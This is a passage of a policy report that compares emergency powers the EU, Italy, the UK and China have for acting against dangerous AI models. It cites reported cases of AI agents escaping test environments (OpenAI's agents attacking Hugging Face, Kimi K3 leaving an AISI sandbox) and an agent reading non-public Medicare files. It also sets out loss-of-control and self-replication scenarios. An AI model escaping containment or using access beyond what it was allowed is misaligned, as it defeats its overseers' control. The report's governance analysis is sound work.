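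If it won on both counts and the powers had been in force all along, OpenAI's public admission of 21 July might have been enough for a prima facie finding that the company had failed to control its risks. A binding order could have followed within days, too late to stop the attack, which had ended on 13 July, but early enough to prevent a repeat.

### The people who would have to do it

The panel that sends alerts did not exist until shortly before the attack. The Commission adopted the rules for setting it up in March 2025. It did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). They serve for two years (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). Nobody could therefore have sent a qualified alert when Anthropic published its warning about Mythos Preview in April.

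After the Mythos warning, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had enough technical staff to enforce its rules. Virkkunen replied that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Indian Express reports that a staff shortage led to an amendment to provide more resources.

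Forty people can read a few dozen questionnaires, so staffing explains at most part of the slow progress in the autumn. It would matter far more in an evaluation, because inspecting the weights and internal tools of even one frontier model is specialised work, and the unit would have to do it while watching every other developer. The panel could help, but its members are outside experts, so the Commission would have to appoint them and presumably wait for their work.

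Critics of the Act say legislators neglected this part. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the law at the Commission who resigned in 2024, told The New York Times that the aim had been to "pass the law and think about implementation later". Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when legislators adopted the Act they could not even imagine what AI can now do.

Supporters answer that the Act was designed to evolve. Virkkunen, speaking for the Commission, likewise says in Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that the EU has the tools it needs and that the rules can keep up because they cover a model's whole life cycle. They are right about anything the Commission can change alone. It can revise its guidelines and adjust the technical threshold for the most capable models, and it added an interim order without going back to Parliament.

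It is less convincing about the exemption for testing, which is in the Act itself. Only Parliament and the Council can amend the Act, and a recent amendment took eight months from proposal to entry into force. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which among other things postponed the rules on high-risk uses, on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was fast by European standards, and legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because the rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August. If AI time horizons double every four months, they quadrupled over the same period.

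Even with more staff and a clearer exemption, the Commission might not want to use its powers. Ursula von der Leyen, its president, met senior officials on 4 September to prepare her programme for the year, and they ended the meeting undecided about whether stricter rules would cost Europe too much if other countries did not follow. Virkkunen has suggested that developers' most alarming statements about their products could be partly marketing. She added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not release it, which is sensible but leaves the decision with the company.

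### Italy's two orders under privacy law

Italy twice restricted a chatbot within days, before any of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. Its data protection authority, the Garante, used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. On 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April the Garante published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the order, with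 clearer notices, a way to object to training and an age check.

The second order was even quicker. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and gave them 20 days to reply. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called their answer completely insufficient and restricted their processing of Italians' data on 30 January.

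Several features of privacy law made this possible. The GDPR covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and Article 58 lets an authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on the use of personal data. The Garante therefore had to show only an apparent breach of data rules, without judging whether either chatbot was dangerous. It could also act alone, because neither company then had an establishment in the EU. When a company does have one, the authority in that country normally takes the lead. Another authority can still act urgently, but its measures can last for up to three months.

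The Garante's internal rules also let its president sign an order in an urgent case before the board has met, as he did for ChatGPT. The order lapses unless the board confirms it at its next meeting. The AI Act has no such confirmation requirement for its interim orders.

A privacy order is meant to protect people's data, so it protects them from a dangerous model only by coincidence. OpenAI could have kept training and testing ChatGPT's successors in California throughout April 2023, as long as it didn't use Italians' data. DeepSeek had published its model's weights, so anyone in Italy who had downloaded them could keep running the model after the order.

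## The United Kingdom's missing frontier AI law and its general emergency powers

Britain has no law on frontier AI, but a general emergency statute lets ministers make almost any rule, lasting up to 30 days. They could use it within hours against a data centre in Slough, but it would have very little effect on one in Virginia.

### The bill that never came

A King's Speech sets out the laws a British government plans to pass. In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, the new Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) reports that a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024 but never appeared, and that a consultation expected in late 2025 still hadn't opened the following spring. According to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s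 broken AI policy*, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary until September 2025, had warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

The government's AI update of 7 September 2026, almost 26 months after the speech, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass the bills it wants, so nearly all of the UK's delay came before there was a bill for Parliament to debate. In Washington, by contrast, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a bill but could not get a hearing.

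Ministers gave their reasons on 11 September, when they rejected calls for an emergency "kill switch". LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government preferred a long-term, "science-led" approach and said any further measures had to be proportionate. Britain's limited reach is a good reason not to expect too much from a British order, but an order could still be useful because some models run in British data centres and some attacks hit British hospitals.

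There is also a commercial worry that regulation could lead developers to delay or withhold models from Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. He cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK has no frontier AI law, so such laws cannot explain all of the EU's figure.

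Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, and on 30 November he announced an AI Cabinet committee that he will chair, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Neither step binds developers, but they could save time in a crisis because the people who would have to agree on an order will already be meeting.

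### Fast tests without legal force

AISI's testing has moved far faster than the legislation. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced 12 days earlier. AISI had only recently regained access to such models after the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

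AISI is constrained more by its lack of legal powers than by money. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that the autumn Budget added £120 million. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that AISI is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so AISI has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that a company will act if AISI considers a model dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British AI policy.

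So AISI can shorten discovery and verification, sometimes to days, but it must then pass its findings to ministers, who have no AI law to act under.

### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make emergency regulations before Parliament has voted on them. Three conditions must hold:

- An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
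- It is necessary to make provision to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it.
- The need is urgent.

An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in all or part of the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Only harms on a fixed list count as damage to human welfare. They include death, illness, property damage and disruption of energy supplies, communications, transport or health services.

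The definition depends on the damage, not its cause, so it can cover harm from AI agents even though nobody had them in mind in 2004. An agent cutting off a city's electricity would qualify, but an agent reading non-public files, as one did on Australia's Medicare portal, would not.

A bad test result is harder to classify. Ministers could argue that a dangerous model is already a "situation" that threatens serious damage, because the list covers harms that a situation *may* cause. But they would also have to show an urgent need for new rules, which would be difficult if the developer says that release is months away and that its containment works.

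New rules can pass the necessity test even if an older law might be enough, as long as relying on that law, or finding out whether ministers can rely on it, would risk serious delay. Officials therefore don't need to spend the first days of a crisis working out whether telecoms or data protection law covers an AI agent.

The monarch normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order made on ministers' advice. If arranging one would take too long, the prime minister, a secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations instead. Ministers should consult the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland if the regulations affect them, but can skip this if the matter is urgent. Whoever makes the regulations must state in writing what the emergency is and declare that the measures are proportionate and compatible with human rights.

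Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Ministers can use them to ban an activity, seize property, override other laws or let an official issue orders. They could make a data centre operator switch off a model or a developer hand over its logs. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

Parliament votes on emergency regulations soon after they are made. Suppose the prime minister signed regulations on 1 March and put them before Parliament the next day. They would lapse at the end of 8 March unless both Houses had approved them, and at the end of 30 March even with approval. If either House was away for more than five days, it would have to return early. Ministers may make new regulations when the old ones lapse. They might need to, because METR's study of Anthropic took 78 days, and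 an investigation of a serious incident could easily take longer than two 30-day periods.

In principle, this procedure is better than the one behind the American order against Claude Fable 5, which had no expiry date or published reasons. Both Houses of Parliament would have had to approve British regulations within about a week.

### An attack by a model hosted abroad

Suppose an AI agent breaks into hospital records systems across England, and doctors have to cancel operations. AISI identifies the model, and the government wants it switched off.

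| Step | Model runs in Britain | Model runs abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an emergency? | Yes, it is disrupting health services | Yes, the Act covers events outside the UK |
| Are new rules necessary and urgent? | Yes, if no other law works in time | Yes, on the same condition |
| Who signs? | The prime minister or another senior minister, the same day | The same |
| Whom does a shutdown order bind? | The data centre's operator | Probably nobody who can switch the model off |
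| What if the operator refuses? | Officials can enter the building and cut the power | Ministers need the other country's help |
| When does Parliament vote? | Within seven days of receiving the regulations | The same |

Ministers probably cannot use the power to give orders to someone abroad. Section 19 says that an emergency may arise outside the UK, but section 23 requires regulations to specify the parts of the UK or the regions to which they apply. Section 22 adds the territorial sea, British fishery limits and the continental shelf, which suggests that the drafters did not expect the regulations to reach a server farm in another country.

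A government lawyer could answer that Parliament can legislate for conduct abroad, and that emergency regulations can make any provision that an Act could. An order to a foreign company might then "have effect in relation to" England because it protects English hospitals. Even if a court accepted this, a company with no staff or property in Britain could ignore the order, since it would face at most a fine from a magistrates' court. Companies with large London offices have more to lose, but their British staff may not be able to shut down a model that runs overseas.

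Ministers could still protect people in Britain by telling internet providers to block known addresses, ordering customers to disconnect the model from their systems and taking hospital networks offline. These measures would limit the damage, but an agent that can rent new servers would have new addresses within hours, and switching off a foreign model would also interrupt every British service that relies on it. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports calls for British firms to rely less on foreign technology for this kind of reason.

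A real case would probably resemble this example. The Commons committee notes that most of the most advanced models come from companies headquartered in the United States or China. For such a model, a call to the US government may achieve more than any British regulation.

### Powers designed for AI emergencies

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a proposal for AI emergency powers in September 2025. Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its conclusion that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". This is right about foreign developers and about the period before a danger becomes an emergency. Taken literally, though, it is too strong, because the 2004 Act would give ministers broad powers over British data centres.

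The centre modelled its plan on Britain's approach to biological security. The government would secure information about threats, require developers and public bodies to manage known risks, rehearse its response with the leading AI companies, and have strong legal powers for an acute incident. Those emergency powers would let it do three things:

- **Obtain information** from AI companies, so that officials can find out which model is involved, where it is running and who has access.
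- **Direct companies' actions**, for example by telling a developer to suspend an agent or preserve its logs.
- **Restrict access** to a model during the crisis.

Companies would also have to report serious incidents, which would give officials a reason to use the powers in the first place.

In the hospital example, the power to restrict access would work best, since the government can enforce it against British networks and customers whatever the developer does. A direction to a foreign developer would have the same problem as regulations under the 2004 Act, unless the new law gave the company something to lose, such as its right to sell to British customers. TIME suggested that the proposal could serve as a model for other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

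A specific law would also save drafting time. Under the 2004 Act, officials have to write the rules during the emergency, including what counts as a shutdown, who checks it and what a company must preserve. An AI law could set these rules beforehand, as several American emergency-order bills attempt to do. However, it would create a permanent power over one industry, which ministers may be tempted to use in situations that fall short of an emergency.

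### Attempts to legislate in 2026

Members of both Houses have tried to fill the gap in the law without waiting for a government bill on frontier AI. Most used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament and updates the security rules for essential services such as energy.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Sobel's amendment, May | Let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems | Ministers did not endorse it |
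| Lord Clement-Jones's amendment, September | Create a last-resort power to order a shutdown | Ministers rejected the idea on 11 September |
| Lord Tarassenko's amendments | Give AISI statutory powers | AISI still had none in mid-November |
| Lord Birt's amendment | Create a single regulator for cyber resilience | Ministers opposed it |
| The government's clause, October | Let officials investigate incidents involving AI | MPs debated it in late November |
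| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Ban superintelligent AI | Scheduled for second reading on 13 November, without government support |
| Crime and Policing Act | Give ministers a power over chatbots | Enacted |

Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted the amendment with the most detailed shutdown power. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* explains that data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it. Ministers would have given operators as much notice as possible, and operators could have challenged the decision in the High Court. Operators would have had to fix the problem before restarting. These duties would have prepared operators to carry out an order, which the 2004 Act does not do for AI. But ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on the amendment with Sobel, explains in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the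 power covered only data centres in the UK, so it would not have reached the model in the hospital example either.

Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes dozens of amendments to the Bill in the Lords, including Tarassenko's, Birt's and 64 from the government. Birt complained that the Bill covers only 12 sectors and leaves out too much of the economy.

In his speech on 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had offered no timetable, new powers or new duties for developers. A week later, ministers tabled an amendment on AI incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry are to follow.

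Smith and Miller disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith, who opposes it, argues that ministers could inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world and penalise those that refuse. She reasons that a developer could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company or data centre uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller works for a company that sells monitoring of AI agents and wants stricter rules, so Miller has a reason to stress the clause's limits, just as Smith has a reason to stress its reach.

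If Smith is right about its reach, the clause partly solves the problem of foreign developers, because a company that sells to British infrastructure could lose those customers if it didn't comply. On either writer's account, officials could use the clause to learn what happened, which would shorten verification. Neither writer describes a power to stop a model.

Sobel's separate Bill would go further than any of the amendments. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the Bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Developing or running such a system would be a crime, and the government would monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build one. The government would also have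 to seek a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

If a ban is passed in advance, officials no longer have to decide whether to prohibit a system, only to verify that the ban covers it. They would have to prove that the system *could* overpower the authorities, preferably before it was finished, and the tests for that do not exist yet. The Bill's rules on precursors are more practical because officials can count chips and inspect data centres.

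More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, but the government called it the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Without government support, the ban will probably not become law, because Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, which has no guaranteed government time in Parliament. The bill is unlikely to get much further than its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

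The chatbot power in the Crime and Policing Act concerns harmful content and would not help ministers respond to an AI agent that breaks into a hospital network.

### Who would carry out an order

Every proposal so far concerns ministers' legal powers. British risk planning has mostly not covered whether anyone is ready to use them. The National Risk Register ranks threats by likelihood and impact, but it treats AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

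Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose that governments plan for AI crises by examining what they could do in response, rather than by estimating how likely each crisis is. Nobody can say how likely an unreleased model is to copy itself onto rented servers, but a government can ask who would notice if it happened today, which agency would take charge and what legal power it could use to stop the model. Defence planners have worked this way for decades. The paper defines a "capability" as something a government can do to a particular target, such as cutting off a deployed model or tracing the computers it uses.

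The team tried the method in the summer of 2026. They collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To avoid picking only the scenarios that came to mind, they chose three yes-or-no features for each class (for example, whether anyone intended the harm) and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. They then listed 65 government capabilities and asked, for each capability in each scenario, whether the scenario called for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.

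They had time to rate 13 of the 65. In loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed up to 12 of those 13, and none of the ones it needed had a realistic substitute. All but one of the 13 generally required preparation. Governments were better placed to handle cyber and biological attacks, where existing agencies could improvise more of the response.

Mengesha and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and say that they hold the ranking lightly. The research team assigned the scores itself, with at most two ratings for each capability, and nobody has tested the scores against a real crisis. The figure of 12 also depends on how one divides up the work, because splitting one task into three would raise the count without making the crisis any harder. What seems robust is that these tasks depend on each other. If a response needs 12 things and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready,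 all 12 will be ready only 28% of the time. (In practice a government that is good at one of them is probably good at others, so the true figure would be higher.)

An order signed under the 2004 Act is only one part of the hospital response. Someone must also trace the agent, reach the right person at the hosting company, confirm that the model is off, look for copies and get the hospitals working again. If the government starts looking for people to do this work only after the prime minister has signed, the response will be delayed even though the order takes effect on the first day.

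Preparation can save time even without a new power. Narayan said that the government's central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses in government computer systems from 50 days to eight. That is a larger gain than most of the amendments could be expected to bring, though the figure is the government's own and fixing a known flaw is much easier than containing an agent.

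The pilot's easiest recommendation to carry out is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance. Britain could do this through its National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out what AI emergencies would require across departments. In October, Narayan announced that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work together on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked in the November debate for an example of an incident that the new clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

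## China's emergency response law applied to AI

China's Emergency Response Law gives officials general rules on who takes charge in an emergency and how far they can go, questions that British ministers would have to work out during an AI emergency. The national legislature passed the law in 2007 and revised it in 2024. It sorts emergencies into grades and lists the measures that governments may take. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order. China added AI to its emergency response system in 2025, as one of many listed items.

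### Four phases and two scales

The law divides emergency management into four phases. In the first, prevention and preparedness, governments write emergency plans and register and inspect sources of danger. The other three are monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The last phase includes finding out what went wrong.

Warnings and responses have separate scales. The colour of a warning depends on how urgent the danger is, how it is developing and how much harm it could do. The level of a response depends on the nature of the event, its reach and the harm it could cause.

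| | Warning | Emergency response | State of emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | An event is imminent or has become more likely | An event has happened | Ordinary measures cannot control an event of the gravest kind |
| Levels | Blue, yellow, orange, red | IV (lowest) to I | None |
| Who declares it | A local government, from the county upwards | The government in charge: usually the county, city or province, depending on severity | The national legislature's standing committee or the State Council (the cabinet) |
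| What it allows | Blue and yellow: start the emergency plan, monitor, inform the public. Orange and red: also put rescue teams on standby, evacuate people, close places at risk | Control the source of danger, ban the use of equipment, suspend business that could make the harm worse | Extraordinary measures under other laws |

The State Council, led by the premier, decides how to respond to the most serious events. Governments routinely use the lower response levels. Xinhua's *China activates emergency response to flooding in Shaanxi province* (2024) reports that, on one day in July 2024, forecasters renewed a yellow alert for rainstorms and the national disaster commission activated a level IV response to floods.

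The law presses officials to act by letting a superior discipline an official who fails to issue a required warning if damage follows. Measures must be proportionate, and the government must state how long it expects the response to last. It must lift the measures when the danger has passed, but they have no fixed expiry date. Governments must file their orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at their own level and report to it when the response is over. Unlike British ministers, they do not need the legislature's approval to keep the measures in force.

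### How AI entered the system

In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan, under which officials are to monitor more than twenty subjects. The list includes the weather, infectious diseases, crop pests and unusual movements in financial markets, and ends with "AI security". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. One item on a list is weak evidence for that, especially since the plan does not name AI among the types of incident it covers.

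Officials would therefore have to classify an AI incident under another category. If an AI agent attacked a power company, they could treat the attack as a network security incident, which the plan classes as an accident. The Party's central cyberspace office, which also operates as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), would coordinate the response. If someone started an epidemic with help from an AI system, the National Health Commission would handle it.

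The evidence that the authorities worry about losing control of AI is better. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this concern to a safety framework of September 2024, drawn up under the CAC's guidance. According to that framework, it could not be ruled out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 update made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Neither version is binding.

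The national plan leaves the exact conditions for each response level to specialised plans. Cybersecurity has had one since 2017, which sets four levels of warning, according to Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017). The industry ministry's plan for data security incidents has four grades of severity. For generative AI, the nearest equivalent is a guide for companies, issued in September 2025 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

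#### Reporting within hours

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, are binding and set much shorter deadlines than American or European AI law. New York, for example, will allow AI developers 72 hours. According to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025), operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident and other network operators have four. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* (2025) describes the deadlines differently, as one hour for serious incidents and 30 minutes for the most critical.

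The reporting deadline runs from when the operator detects the incident, so the Chinese rules share the main weakness of the American ones. In the Medicare case, a four-hour deadline would have brought notice only one day earlier than a 24-hour deadline. The Chinese rules do give companies a reason to report. According to the law firm Linklaters, regulators may reduce or waive an operator's liability if it took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

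The rules also apply only after harm has happened. The CAC's questions and answers on the rules define an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or the data and applications in them, so a dangerous test result in a sealed laboratory does not qualify. The severity guide in the 2023 draft also grades incidents only by their consequences. An incident would usually reach the top grade if, for example, it cut off water, power or transport for more than 10 million people, leaked the personal data of more than 100 million, or caused direct losses of 100 million yuan (about $14 million).

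### From a failed test to a warning colour

Zhang and colleagues want to bring capability tests into the first two phases, before any harm occurs. Their paper, first circulated in November 2025, proposes that China require frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance, commits to testing for them and states what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. The thresholds and planned safeguards belong to the prevention phase, and the regular tests to monitoring.

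Regulators could enforce this through China's existing pre-launch review. Under rules from 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. The current standard covers 31 risks in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues propose that providers also submit a safety policy and that the assessment include tests for catastrophic risk. They point out that a February 2024 draft of the standard mentioned AI systems that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons.

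In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety research group, published a framework for testing models against "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on development or release. The lines are limits for developers and have no legal connection to the government's yellow and red warnings.

Neither the paper nor the national plan specifies which test result should lead to which colour. The following example is hypothetical, but each step uses a power or duty in the existing texts.

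Suppose a company in a district of Beijing has set its red line at a model's ability to copy itself to another computer without help. In a sealed test, its new model does so in 3 of 20 attempts, and the copies never leave the laboratory.

1. **The company acts.** Its policy requires it to postpone the launch and strengthen its containment.
2. **The company reports.** The deadlines for cybersecurity incidents do not apply, because nothing has been harmed. But Article 60 of the Emergency Response Law requires anyone who finds an abnormal situation that could lead to an emergency to report it immediately. The company might argue that a contained test is not abnormal, so regulators would do better to name reportable test results in advance.
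3. **Officials assess the risk.** The district government can consult experts. If it thinks a major emergency is possible, it must tell the city at once. The cyberspace office would probably become involved here.
4. **The government chooses a colour.** The possible harm is great, but the urgency is low while every copy is secure. Yellow would be reasonable. If the company could not account for one of the copies, orange or red would be.
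5. **The warning takes effect.** A yellow warning obliges officials to start an emergency plan, collect information and keep reassessing the danger. Orange would let them put response teams on standby and increase protection for important infrastructure.

Under the law, an orange or red warning would do more to prepare possible victims than to restrain the developer. The measures include closing places exposed to a danger, which does not obviously cover the laboratory causing it. The law's express power to suspend harmful business activities applies once an emergency has happened. The national plan goes further and lists suspending business and production among the measures governments may take after a warning, if necessary and in accordance with the law. A city could cite the plan to stop the company's work, but the company could ask which law authorises the suspension.

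Officials may have a better option in the prevention phase. Article 33 requires local governments to register sources of danger that could easily cause an accident and to order the organisations responsible to take precautions. If a frontier model counted as such a source, the city could order tighter containment without declaring a warning. The regulator could also refuse to register the model, but that would only stop the public launch. Models can cause harm before then, as OpenAI's unreleased models did when they attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

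Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to earthquake monitoring. But a developer that tests its own models, unlike a seismologist, owns what it is measuring, and it can choose easy tests, set high thresholds or delay a report. The researchers accept that self-regulation can lead to underreporting and that thresholds work poorly for dangers nobody has thought of. Chinese developers' record so far is not encouraging, as three of them promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks and none had done so by December 2025.

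A legal requirement would address the missing documents. To address weak tests, regulators would need to run some of the tests themselves or hire someone independent of the company to run them.

### Whether China acts faster

China is often said to regulate AI faster than democracies do, and some of the dates support this.

| Measure | Count starts | Count ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for public generative AI services | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | In force, August 2023 | 8 to 9 months |
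| Cybersecurity incident reporting | Published draft, December 2023 | Adoption, September 2025 | 21 months |
| Revision of the Emergency Response Law | First draft, December 2021 | Adoption, June 2024 | 30 months |
| General AI law | State Council's work plan, May 2023 | Still in preparation in November 2026 | At least 42 months |

The generative AI rules are the strongest case, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT's release, about four times as long as China's took. The Chinese rules also take effect quickly in each case, because a provider must satisfy the regulator before launch. But much of what it must show is about content, including that its model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues cite one work that finds Chinese AI rules emphasise content safety over other risks, and another, from the Asia Society, that finds control of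 information is the government's primary concern.

Chinese regulators can also move quickly on data security. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database published a warning in February, and the national computer emergency team warned in March that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or business data. That month Reuters reported, citing sources, that the authorities had told state-owned companies and government agencies to restrict its use. This is the closest public example of a Chinese response to an AI agent that does things its user did not intend, though the dangers were far from catastrophic.

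The other dates in the table look much like European ones. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China adopted National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures* (2025) dates the draft reporting rules to 8 December 2023. The CAC took 21 months to finish them, although no legislature had to vote, while the EU amended its AI Act in eight months with two legislative votes. *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024) compares the two drafts and the final text of the revised law, which took effect four months after its adoption. China's speed seems to depend on how much its leaders care about a subject, as the US government's did in the Fable case.

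Grading emergencies in advance does not guarantee a quick response either. Cao Yanlin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak local governments were unsure whether to apply the Emergency Response Law or the law on infectious diseases. The revised Emergency Response Law settles which takes precedence. A separate law on public health emergencies followed only in September 2025, more than five years after the outbreak. An AI incident could cause similar confusion, since officials might see it as a cybersecurity incident, an industrial accident or a crime.

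#### Little public action on catastrophic risk

In 2026 Chinese regulators did more about frontier systems, but mostly through guidance and plans. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken a duty to improve. A mandatory national standard for agent safety would be firmer, but it was still being drafted in September, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a longer version of the same Reuters report.

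*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that a state-led safety benchmark deals with data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that leave their test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI had admitted 42 days earlier that its agents had done this. *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* (Báo Mới) reported that on 3 November a planning agency official said the agency was speeding up legislation covering a model's whole life cycle, and that developers must disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised companies transition periods, which will lengthen the wait for the rules to take effect.

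In August Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment at Britain's AISI. The Straits Times mentions no Chinese measure against Moonshot in response. Suspending Moonshot's service might have achieved little, because Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek had done before Italy's order against it.

The fines in the Emergency Response Law would not deter a large developer. If a company's failure to take precautions leads to an emergency of the second-lowest grade or worse, the fine is at most 1 million yuan (about $140,000). The same article also allows an order to stop operating or the loss of a licence, either of which would cost a large developer far more.

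### What outsiders cannot see

Officials and developers may have acted without saying so publicly. Government departments must file their emergency plans with the State Council, but the Emergency Response Law does not require them to publish the plans, so an unpublished plan for a loss of control could exist. Outsiders also cannot tell whether any developer has reported a failed test, or whether officials have privately told one to stop. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the findings. China might share more through the AI incident channel it agreed with the United States in September 2026, though not necessarily with the public.

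The law requires governments to publish information about emergencies promptly and, during a warning period, to manage news coverage of their forecasts. In its 2021 explanation of the draft revision, the State Council conceded that flaws in how officials reported and published information had made it less timely and less accurate.

This secrecy also makes Chinese response times hard to compare with those of other countries, such as Australia's in the Medicare case. In China the first public sign of a danger may be the order that deals with it, and a response time measured from that order will always look short.

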